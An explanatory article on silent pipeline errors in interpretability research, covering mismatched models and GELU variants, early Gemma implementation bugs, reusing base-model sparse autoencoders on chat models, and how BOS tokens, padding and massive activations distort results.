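# Silent pipeline errors and false confidence in interpretability results

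## What is a silent pipeline error, and why does interpretability invite it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers run a trained network on text or images, record the numbers it computes along the way, analyse them, and publish claims about what the network represents or how it arrives at an answer. The pipeline is the whole chain from the network's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and the input data to the published claim. Some bugs in a pipeline stop the program with an error message. A silent pipeline error is a bug that lets the program finish and produce a plausible result about something other than what the researcher meant to study, such as the wrong network, word or layer.

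Such results now bear on the oversight of AI systems in use. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a network's internal numbers into text, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### One sentence through a transformer

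Most of the research discussed here concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. GPT-2 small, a much-studied example, has 12 layers. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, gives this model the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary".

The model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens. A leading space counts as part of the token, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different entries. The sentence becomes 16 tokens, and the library adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front, which many models are designed to receive at position 0. The model then looks up each token's row in a table of embeddings, or starting vectors. Calvin University's *Demo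 of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* prints the size of this table for a model of the GPT-2 type, which has 50,257 rows, one per vocabulary token, with 768 numbers in each.

The embedding, together with a vector that encodes the token's position, is the starting value of the residual stream. This is the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified form are:

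x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + Feedforward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, which is how information about "Mary" can reach the final " to". The feedforward block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the starting vector and every block's output.

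An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. If a researcher keeps only the residual stream after each layer, a 17-token sentence in a 12-layer model yields 204 activations of 768 numbers each. Nothing in those numbers identifies the model, layer or token they came from. The researcher's code has to keep track of that, and many silent errors start with mistakes in this tracking.

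Before a block uses the residual stream, the network rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts the result by learned amounts. RMSNorm, which newer models such as Llama 2 use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Ignoring the learned amounts, LayerNorm turns the vector (2, 4, 6) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). Each gives the same output for (4, 8, 12) as for (2, 4, 6). The vector in the stream therefore differs from the vector the block works on, and a researcher can record either one.

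At the end, the network normalises the last vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In the TransformerLens run, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and " John" has 15.35 and 4.54%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the gap of 2.74 makes " Mary" about e^2.74, or 15, times as probable as " John". Researchers often use this gap to measure how well the model does the task.

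### The same sentence through a study

Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-2 small keeps track of which name occurs twice, since the repeated name is the one that should not receive the milk. The researcher first loads the weights and the matching tokeniser, usually by name from an online repository. The tokeniser then converts thousands of similar sentences into tokens. Next the researcher chooses a hook point, the named place in the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) where code reads or replaces an activation. Here it might be the residual stream after layer 6, at the final " to". Running a large model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so the researcher saves the activations the hook returns, which are then called cached activations. The analysis may use them weeks later without running the model again.

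One common analysis is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The researcher trains it on the 768 numbers for each sentence, paired with the correct name, and scores it on sentences not used in training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that usually has far more entries than the activation has numbers. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name.

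Researchers evaluate an SAE in several ways. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Reconstruction loss is the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when that feature is active.

None of these shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run to see how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy, inserting them into one about the capital of France, and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. An older family of methods produces saliency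 maps, which are pictures or lists of scores that attribute a prediction to particular inputs.

The study ends with a conclusion such as "by layer 6, GPT-2 small represents the repeated name", which depends on every earlier step. If the code counts tokens without the BOS token while the cache includes it, the vectors come from " milk" instead of " to". If layer numbering starts at 0 in one library and at 1 in another, the vectors come from the wrong layer. In both cases, the probe still receives 768 numbers per sentence, trains, and produces a percentage.

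### Silent faults and misread methods

Software engineers call this kind of error a silent bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error, from silent bugs, which produce wrong outputs or wrong gradients without any such sign. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports for Keras, a popular programming interface for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one, a user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it immediately and measured 50%. The loss was zero both times, so someone who checked only the loss would have missed the bug. Tambon and colleagues add that users who do notice an odd result tend to suspect their own code before the framework.

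Interpretability code is built on such frameworks and inherits their faults. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual source of model code. Before the update, layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple, a short list whose first item is the array of activations. Afterwards they returned the array itself, which according to Dumas "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". For example, code that takes the first item of the tuple gets the activations for every text in the batch, but the same code applied to the array gets the activations of the first text only. If a later step combines these with data for the whole batch, the numerical library may copy them to fill the gap, and the program keeps running.

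A silent pipeline error can also occur without a bug in this sense. Every function may work as documented while the researcher passes in the name of the wrong model. Some choices are errors only in combination. For example, the TransformerLens tutorial adds a BOS token although OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with one, because the model often behaves more stably that way. Either setting is defensible, but it is a mistake to train an SAE under one and apply it under the other.

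People can also misinterpret the results of a pipeline that works correctly, which is a different problem. The model, token, layer and arithmetic are all as intended, but the conclusion still does not follow. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case involving BERT, an early language model from Google. Human annotators looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT's activations and named what the texts had in common. When the texts came from another data set, they gave the same direction a dramatically different meaning. The activations were recorded correctly in both cases, and the mistake was to treat what the texts from one data set had in common as the meaning of the direction.

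*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a more contested example. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Researchers had found neurons in image models that responded to unrelated things, most famously to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that when networks run out of neurons, they use the same one for unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that the mixing in the late layers of the image model InceptionV1 instead came from flaws in its architecture, and that weak tools made it look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, the original measurements could all be correct even though the conclusion drawn from them was wrong.

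In practice, researchers can distinguish a pipeline error from a misread method by rerunning the analysis with correct code. Fixing a pipeline error changes the numbers, or at least what they measure, but if the code was already correct and researchers misread the method, they will get the same numbers, which still won't support their conclusion.

### Why interpretability is exposed

An engineer who breaks an image classifier usually finds out, because accuracy on labelled pictures drops. An interpretability researcher has no labels for checking a claim such as "layer 6 represents the repeated name". Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can obtain a ground truth for toy networks, by writing the weights by hand or by compiling a known program into them. For a network that learned its own weights, researchers' expectations are a poor substitute for that ground truth. Sharkey and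 colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). A person might do this by carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform (a decomposition into waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect. Strangeness is therefore little help in finding faults, since a strange result may be a discovery and a familiar one may be an artefact.

Interpretability tools can also give good-looking results on the wrong data. A linear probe on 768-dimensional activations can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 769 examples, unless the points line up in some special way. Testing on fresh examples guards against this overfitting, but not against using the wrong layer. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vectors just before and after it often share most of their content, and a probe on the neighbouring layer may score almost as well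 as one on the intended layer. SAEs are trained to reconstruct whatever vectors they receive, even those from a network with random weights.

The only check left is the reader's judgement, and readers judge by plausibility. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can find convincing explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activations, and that treating hypotheses as conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in the field. A similar warning comes from neuroscience, where a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show activity.

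Plausibility is an even weaker guide when the output is fluent text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful, or even readable, yet they read like sensible accounts of what the activation represents. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers corroborated those findings with independent methods. Such corroboration also matters for pipeline errors, because a description of an activation from the wrong layer would presumably read just as smoothly.

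### What a possible fault does to the evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a pipeline fault can matter. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. With a sound pipeline, a good-looking result appears with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. With a broken pipeline, it appears with probability 0.6 either way, because the output no longer depends on whether the hypothesis is true. Averaging over the chance of a fault and applying Bayes' rule gives the following.

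| Chance that the pipeline is broken | Good-looking result if true | Good-looking result if false | Probability of the hypothesis after a good-looking result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A 20% chance of a fault lowers confidence in the finding by seven percentage points. A good-looking result makes a fault slightly more likely, raising the chance from 20% to 21%, because a sound pipeline produces such a result 55% of the time on average and a broken one 60% of the time. Researchers who look for bugs only when a result disappoints them will miss faults of this kind.

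Repeating the study with the same code helps less than one might expect. Suppose the researcher reruns it on new sentences, and that a broken pipeline that gave a good-looking result once will give it again. If the pipeline were known to be sound, two good results would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.95. With a 20% initial chance of a fault, they raise it to only 0.83, and the chance of a fault rises to 26%.

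Better evidence has to come from checks on the pipeline itself. A parity test runs two implementations of the same model on the same input and checks that they produce the same numbers. An identity substitution test replaces an activation with itself, which should leave the output unchanged. A known-answer test runs the whole pipeline on a case whose correct result is already known. A randomised-model baseline repeats the analysis after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the finding still appears, it cannot have depended on anything the network learned.

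## Is the model being measured the one the claim is about?

The names researchers use to load models are easy to confuse. Developers release many language models in at least two versions: a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat (or instruction-tuned) version, trained further from the base weights to follow instructions and decline some requests. Often only a suffix separates their names, as with Google's gemma-2-2b, a base model, and gemma-2-2b-it, its chat version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used both, and one sentence of its appendix gives the chat model the base model's name. Readers can tell from the context which model the researchers meant, but a loading script with the same mistake would load the base model.

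A script that loads the base model instead of the chat model will usually run without an error. Loading code copies stored arrays of weights into a network, and it can detect a missing array or one of the wrong shape. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, changes the weights but usually not the shapes of the arrays. The two versions also produce activations of the same length, so a probe or SAE made for one will run on vectors from the other. A researcher studying how the chat model refuses requests would then be analyzing a network that never had that training, and the pipeline would still return a ranking of layers or a list of features.

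Two more mix-ups are possible with Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying how training works. EleutherAI trained each size of model once on a large text collection called the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. The two versions share an architecture, and the second has "deduped" in its name. Using the wrong version may hardly matter for a study of grammar, but a study of how models memorise repeated passages would be about the wrong training data. EleutherAI also published checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. All the checkpoints of a model share its name, and a researcher selects one with a separate setting called the revision. A script that omits this setting loads the default weights, even if the researcher wanted a different training step.

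Even an unchanged script can load different weights later. Apollo Research made *gpt2_noLN* by fine-tuning GPT-2 small while gradually switching off LayerNorm. According to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the model has five versions from different training schedules, and v4 replaced v2 as the default as of 6 September 2024. A script that loaded the default before and after the switch would have used two different networks under the same name. A researcher who records the repository commit can get the same files again.

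This model also shows that the weights alone do not determine what a network computes. It loads as an ordinary GPT-2, with its LayerNorm blocks still in place. LayerNorm adds a constant ε to the variance and divides by the square root of the sum. Normally ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Apollo Research set it to 10^12, so that each block divides by about a million, and set the learned scale to a million to cancel the division. Code that loaded these weights but kept GPT-2's usual ε of 0.00001 would produce enormous activations, which someone would probably notice. Smaller mismatches between weights and code are harder to spot. OpenAI made one while building what was then the largest set of neuron explanations.

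### OpenAI's neuron explanations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Each neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in a feedforward block. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, the OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron and asked what the neuron responded to. They scored the explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's recorded activation on every token. OpenAI published explanations for about 300,000 neurons, along with activation values.

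Those values depend on the activation function, a fixed formula that the feedforward block applies to each neuron's input x. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Its exact definition is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Programmers also use an approximation:

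GELU(x) ≈ ½x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

OpenAI used the tanh approximation of GELU in GPT-2. Hugging Face's configuration page lists the model's default as "gelu_new", the library's label for this formula, and a code comment in Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer* describes the formula as identical to the one in OpenAI's GPT. GPT-2's weights adapted to the approximation during training, so running the model with the exact formula would be a bug.

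The labels make it easy to pick the wrong version of GELU. In Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.gelu*, the function named "gelu_accurate" computes the tanh approximation, while "gelu" calls the function built into the machine learning library PyTorch. In the forum thread *GELU Pytorch formula?*, a programmer had expected that built-in function to use the tanh version, and another user explained that it uses the exact formula by default. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the exact formula, x · Φ(x), for all the models it covers, including a replication of GPT-2, though this may be shorthand.

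OpenAI's code repository for the project carries a correction. According to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, an automatic summary of the repository, OpenAI had run the GPT-2 models with a faulty GELU implementation, which caused "minor discrepancies" in the neuron values. Bills and colleagues thank a colleague for checking the code and noticing problems with tokenisation, but the GELU bug still made it into the published dataset.

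SourcePulse gives neither the size of the discrepancies nor the formula that OpenAI used by mistake, but we can compare the candidates at an input of 1. The tanh formula first gives 1 + 0.044715 = 1.044715. Multiplying by √(2/π), about 0.7979, gives 0.8336. The tanh of that is 0.6824, and adding 1 and halving gives 0.8412. The exact formula gives Φ(1), or 0.8413. The table also includes a third version that some programs use for speed, x · σ(1.702x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

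| Input x | Tanh formula (GPT-2) | Exact formula | Sigmoid shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.0454 | −0.0455 | −0.0643 |
| 1 | 0.8412 | 0.8413 | 0.8458 |
| 2 | 1.9546 | 1.9545 | 1.9357 |

For the same input, the exact and tanh formulas never differ by more than 0.0005, which is too little to show up reliably in 16-bit arithmetic. The sigmoid shortcut differs from the exact formula by up to about 0.02. The discrepancies in the dataset could be larger than either figure, because an error in one block changes the residual stream and therefore the inputs to all later blocks.

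Even so, the error could have only a limited effect on the explanations. All three formulas multiply x by a positive number, so for the same input they agree on whether an activation is above zero. They also all increase for positive x, so they rank positive inputs in the same order. The five top excerpts could therefore change only where errors from earlier blocks had shifted the inputs and two excerpts were nearly tied. The scores depend on how activations vary across tokens. If a neuron peaks at 5, an error of 0.02 is 0.4% of the peak and will hardly affect its score, but the error could matter more for a neuron whose activations are always tiny. The error matters most to people who use the activation values directly. *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), for example, starts from the values OpenAI published.

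The explanations had a much bigger problem that correct code would not have fixed. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations that scored at least 0.8, a score that only about 0.6% of neurons reached. The neurons were active, meaning their value was above zero, in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they would be. The explanations covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

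Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the scoring, which used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation loses points only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts, which is unlikely in a large collection of text. Huang and colleagues also swapped neuron values between prompts. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out affected the model's answers no more than randomly chosen ones did. A bug that changes the scores in the third or fourth decimal place, or even the second, is a minor reason to distrust the explanations by comparison.

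### The first public code for Gemma

Google released its Gemma models in early 2024, and several groups wrote code to run them. In *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, Daniel and Michael (2024) report the faults they found by comparing these versions. They run Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, and the post also promotes their corrected code, but most of the faults are simple enough to check with arithmetic.

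One bug concerned rotary position embeddings, which Gemma's attention blocks use to take word order into account. They rotate pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. The Keras version of Gemma stored positions in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. The two tokens then got the same rotation, which removed the information about which came first. Daniel and Michael found essentially the same problem in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which fixed it in version 4.38.2. Bfloat16 represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, so the rounding doesn't affect short prompts. A researcher who tried the model on a few sentences would see nothing wrong, and might then run it on documents long enough for the rounding to matter.

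The public code also used the exact version of GELU as the activation function, but Gemma needs the tanh version. When Daniel and Michael published their post on 6 March 2024, they had submitted a correction for the PyTorch version of Gemma and were still working on one for Transformers.

An implementation can also be wrong because it is more precise than the original. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by the square root of the embedding dimension, which for the larger model is √3072, or about 55.4256. Google's code rounds this to 55.5 in bfloat16, so an implementation that keeps the extra digits scales every embedding by about 0.13% less than Google's does. As with GPT-2's approximate GELU, a correct implementation matches the computation the weights were trained with, even where that computation is less exact.

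The first public code for Gemma 2, the next generation, left out an operation called soft-capping, which replaces a score s with c · tanh(s/c) to keep it between −c and c. With a cap of 50, a score of 5 becomes 4.98, but a score of 100 becomes 48.2. Soft-capping has no weights, so leaving it out causes no error when the model loads. The outputs also barely change as long as the scores stay small, so the model can pass a casual test and go wrong only on inputs that produce large scores.

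Daniel and Michael measured numerical differences in the models and differences in training loss, but did not examine any interpretability results. Still, because of the faults, "Gemma" doesn't fully describe what a study from those months measured. Two researchers who loaded the same weights, one with Transformers 4.38.1 and the other with 4.38.2, would have run slightly different networks.

### Using a base model's SAE on the chat model

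Some researchers deliberately train an SAE on the base model and reuse it on the chat version, because training an SAE takes a lot of compute. Experiments on this practice also show what would happen if someone did it by accident.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, using the residual stream at a middle layer. They then put each SAE into the chat model and measured the model's prediction loss on text from the Pile.

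| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat version | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | base version | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat version | 2.99 | 3.42 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base version | 2.99 | 3.23 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat version | 3.13 | 3.19 | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base version | 3.13 | 10.12 | −1,499% |

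On Mistral, the base SAE raised the loss almost as little as the chat model's own SAE did. On Qwen, it gave a lower loss than the chat SAE, although it captured less of the variance. A researcher who judged the two Qwen SAEs by loss alone would choose the one from the wrong model. On Gemma, the base SAE failed completely. Its variance explained was negative, which means its reconstruction was worse than using the average activation every time. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions.

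The figures leave out activations of extreme size, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the BOS token and at line breaks. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the variance that the base SAE explained on Mistral fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, while the loss rose only from 1.80 to 1.84. They could repair the mismatch by training the Mistral SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model, which brought it close to an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

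*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (September 2024), a student project, extended the test to models with specialised training. An SAE from base Mistral-7B worked about as well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, adding 0.16 to the loss compared with 0.15 on the base model. An SAE from base Gemma 2B added 4.21 on a version for Python code, compared with 0.51 on the base model. The activations also differed more between the two Gemma versions, a sign that the SAE might not transfer well. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.67, compared with 0.96 for the Mistral pair.

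The Gemma failure is obvious in the loss, but not in every common measure. The number of active features per token rose from about 54 to 85. That is still only 0.5% of the SAE's 16,384 features, within the study's rule of thumb that a healthy SAE uses fewer than 1%. Someone who looked at the active features without running the reconstruction tests would find a short list for each token, just as with a working SAE.

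With some SAEs, the number of active features doesn't give even a weak sign that the activations come from a different model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and deliberately applied it to later versions that had been through chat training and other fine-tuning. This SAE keeps the 64 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so at most 64 are active per token whether or not the activations come from the model it was trained on.

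Later studies mostly support reuse. In the unlearning study with the misnamed Gemma model, a base SAE for Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's, so the failure on the first Gemma did not recur. *DLM-Scope* (2026) covers Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes. Base and chat SAEs behaved almost identically in the chat model except at the deepest layer tested, where the base SAE's effect on the loss diverged. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAE weights between models of different sizes using an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), and found that small and large models represent text in very similar ways. If that holds across sizes, it is less surprising that two versions of the same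 model remain compatible.

Average loss can still hide damage to what a study is about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took Google's public base SAEs for Gemma and trained them further on chat data. The original and adapted versions had similar losses. The paper then used each SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction, a vector in the chat model's activations associated with declining a request. The reconstruction's cosine similarity with the original vector was 0.98 for the adapted SAE and 0.86 for the base SAE. The paper describes this gap as slight, but it looks larger when the figures are squared. Measured by squared length, about 4% of the adapted SAE's reconstruction is perpendicular to the refusal direction, compared with 26% of the base SAE's.

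One would expect this if fine-tuning changes a few behaviours and leaves most of the model unchanged. A base SAE would then do well on ordinary text, which makes up most of any average, and worst on what the chat model learned in fine-tuning. Researchers who study grammar or geography in a chat model can probably reuse a base SAE safely. Those who study refusal or other behaviours learned in chat training have more reason to check the SAE on those behaviours, since a good overall loss is weak evidence that it works there.

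All of these experiments put an SAE from one version of a model into another version. If a researcher loads the base model by mistake and also uses the base model's SAE, the two match, so the loss, the variance explained and the number of active features will all look normal. Only the model's name in the published claim will be wrong. Measuring the model's loss without the SAE can help catch this mistake. On the same kind of text, Kissane and colleagues measured a loss of 1.51 for base Mistral-7B and 1.70 for the chat version, so a researcher who expects 1.70 and gets 1.51 has probably loaded the wrong model.

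## How do tokens, padding and text length distort a result?

A researcher who has loaded the right model can still give it the wrong input. The model receives text as a list of token numbers. The software that prepares this list may add tokens the researcher did not type, split words in unexpected places, or pad short texts with filler tokens. The model accepts any list of valid numbers, so mistakes at this stage rarely produce an error message.

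### One prompt, two lists of tokens

Some tokenisers automatically add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to a text, and others don't. In *Is there no BOS token?*, the Hugging Face user viktoroo ran the same command on the word "test" with two tokenisers. The tokeniser of SmolLM2, a small model with a Llama-like architecture, returned one token ID, 2129. The Llama 3 tokeniser returned two, 128000 and 1985, where 128000 is the BOS token.

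Even models from one family can differ in whether their tokenisers add a BOS token. Another user, khaimai, noticed in *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default* that the tokeniser of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium leaves out the BOS token that the tokeniser of Phi-3-mini adds. A script that compares the two models would give only one of them a BOS token. Libraries also have their own defaults. TransformerLens, for example, adds a BOS token for GPT-2, so moving a study from one library to another can change the input.

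An extra token at the front moves every other token along by one. Here are some positions from the sentence about John and Mary, tokenised both ways:

| Position | Without BOS | With BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "After" | BOS |
| 1 | " John" | "After" |
| 3 | " Mary" | " and" |
| 9 | " John" | "," |
| 10 | " gave" | " John" |

Suppose the researcher wants the activation at the second " John" and counts its position without the BOS token, but the cache includes that token. The researcher then reads position 9, which holds the comma. GPT-2 processes each token without access to later ones, so the comma's activation contains nothing about the name that follows, and a probe for that name will probably do badly. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the researcher counts the BOS token and the cache lacks it, position 10 holds " gave", and attention may already have copied information about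 " John" there, so the probe could score well despite reading the wrong token.

According to the notes in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a copy of the library's source code, most off-by-one position errors come from the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) setting. The notes recommend turning it off when tokenising a fragment of a longer prompt. Otherwise, code that measures the length of " John" counts two tokens instead of one.

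Spaces cause a related problem, since a leading space is part of the token. The same notes warn that two pieces of text may produce different tokens when joined than they do separately. For example, someone might end a prompt with "to " and score the answer "Mary", although the model would normally predict " Mary" directly after " to". The trailing space makes the prompt unusual for the model, and "Mary" has a separate logit from " Mary". The code can still subtract the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" and return a plausible difference.

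Using another model's tokeniser does more damage, although the program may still run. Token numbers are row numbers in an embedding table. Llama's tokeniser turns "test" into two numbers, 128000 for the BOS token and 1985 for the word. If someone passed both to SmolLM2, the program would stop at 128000, because SmolLM2's table has only about 49,000 rows. Without the BOS token, SmolLM2 would process whichever unrelated token is in row 1985, and the program would raise no error.

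Chat models take conversations in a fixed format, which a short program called a chat template produces by placing markers around each message. If a researcher leaves the template out, the model may continue the text like a document instead of answering it. The last token before the reply is then, for example, the question mark instead of the marker that opens the model's turn, so an analysis of the last token covers the wrong position. If the researcher applies the template twice, the user's message appears to contain a conversation of its own. Many templates also write a BOS token at the start, and the tokeniser may add a second one when it converts the formatted text into numbers.

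### Padding counted as text

Models process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Padding placed after the text does not affect the real tokens, because they cannot draw on anything that comes later, but it can still distort the analysis. Suppose a text has 100 real tokens with an average loss of 3.3 and 28 padding tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.01. Averaging over all 128 gives 2.58, which makes the model look much better than it is. Code that takes the last position also gets a padding token for every text except the longest. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) avoid this in their reproduction of a study of GPT-2 small by specifying each prompt's "final real token".

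Padding on the left can change the activations themselves, because every real token comes after it. The code has to supply an attention mask, which lists the positions the model should ignore. It must also number the positions from the first real token, or GPT-2 will add the wrong position vectors. GPT-2 has no dedicated padding token, so programmers usually reuse its end-of-text token, which is also its BOS token. A mask that excludes every token with that ID also excludes the BOS token.

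### Why position 0 matters so much

Losing one token out of hundreds can matter if it is the first, which has a special role in many models. Each part of an attention block, called a head, distributes weights over the current and earlier positions. These weights must add up to 1, even when none of those positions is useful to the head. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the weight then tends to collect on a token with little content, usually the first, because that is the only position every later token can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

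These tokens also carry massive activations, a few numbers far larger than the rest. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, which requires the largest number to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feedforward blocks that strongly amplify vectors pointing in a particular direction. The large numbers persist in the residual stream through the middle of the network, and the next normalisation step turns different first tokens into almost the same vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, once the large values appear, the first token's activation points in nearly the same direction for every input. A researcher may therefore find very little information at position 0 about the word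 there.

Owen and colleagues tested whether models depend on these values. In LLaMA-2-7B, setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Replacing the values with their average left perplexity at 5.13. The model depends on these values, but they hardly vary between texts.

Owen and colleagues also ran the models with and without the BOS token:

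| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.22 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |

GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 predict text equally well without the BOS token. The two Gemma 2 models lose all their massive activations and predict text far worse. The original Gemma 7B practically stops working, with a perplexity of about 311 million. Measuring the loss therefore makes a missing BOS token easy to detect in Gemma, but not in LLaMA-2 or GPT-2, even though every position has shifted.

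### How one token can dominate an average

Variance depends on squared distances, so very large activations count far more than the rest. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the activation at position 0 has norm 3,000 while the other 127 have norm 100. The first contributes 9,000,000 to the sum of squares and the others contribute 1,270,000 together, so one token accounts for 88% of the total.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly this affects real models. They computed the share of variance that lies along a single direction, the one in which the activations vary most, and then repeated the calculation without the first position. These are their results for texts of up to 128 tokens:

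| Model and input | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, without BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, one position per text accounts for almost the entire effect. Many researchers drop position 0 to remove it, but the table shows that this does not always work. In Llama, dropping position 0 works only if the BOS token is present. Without that token, large activations evidently appear at other positions too. In Qwen, dropping position 0 makes almost no difference.

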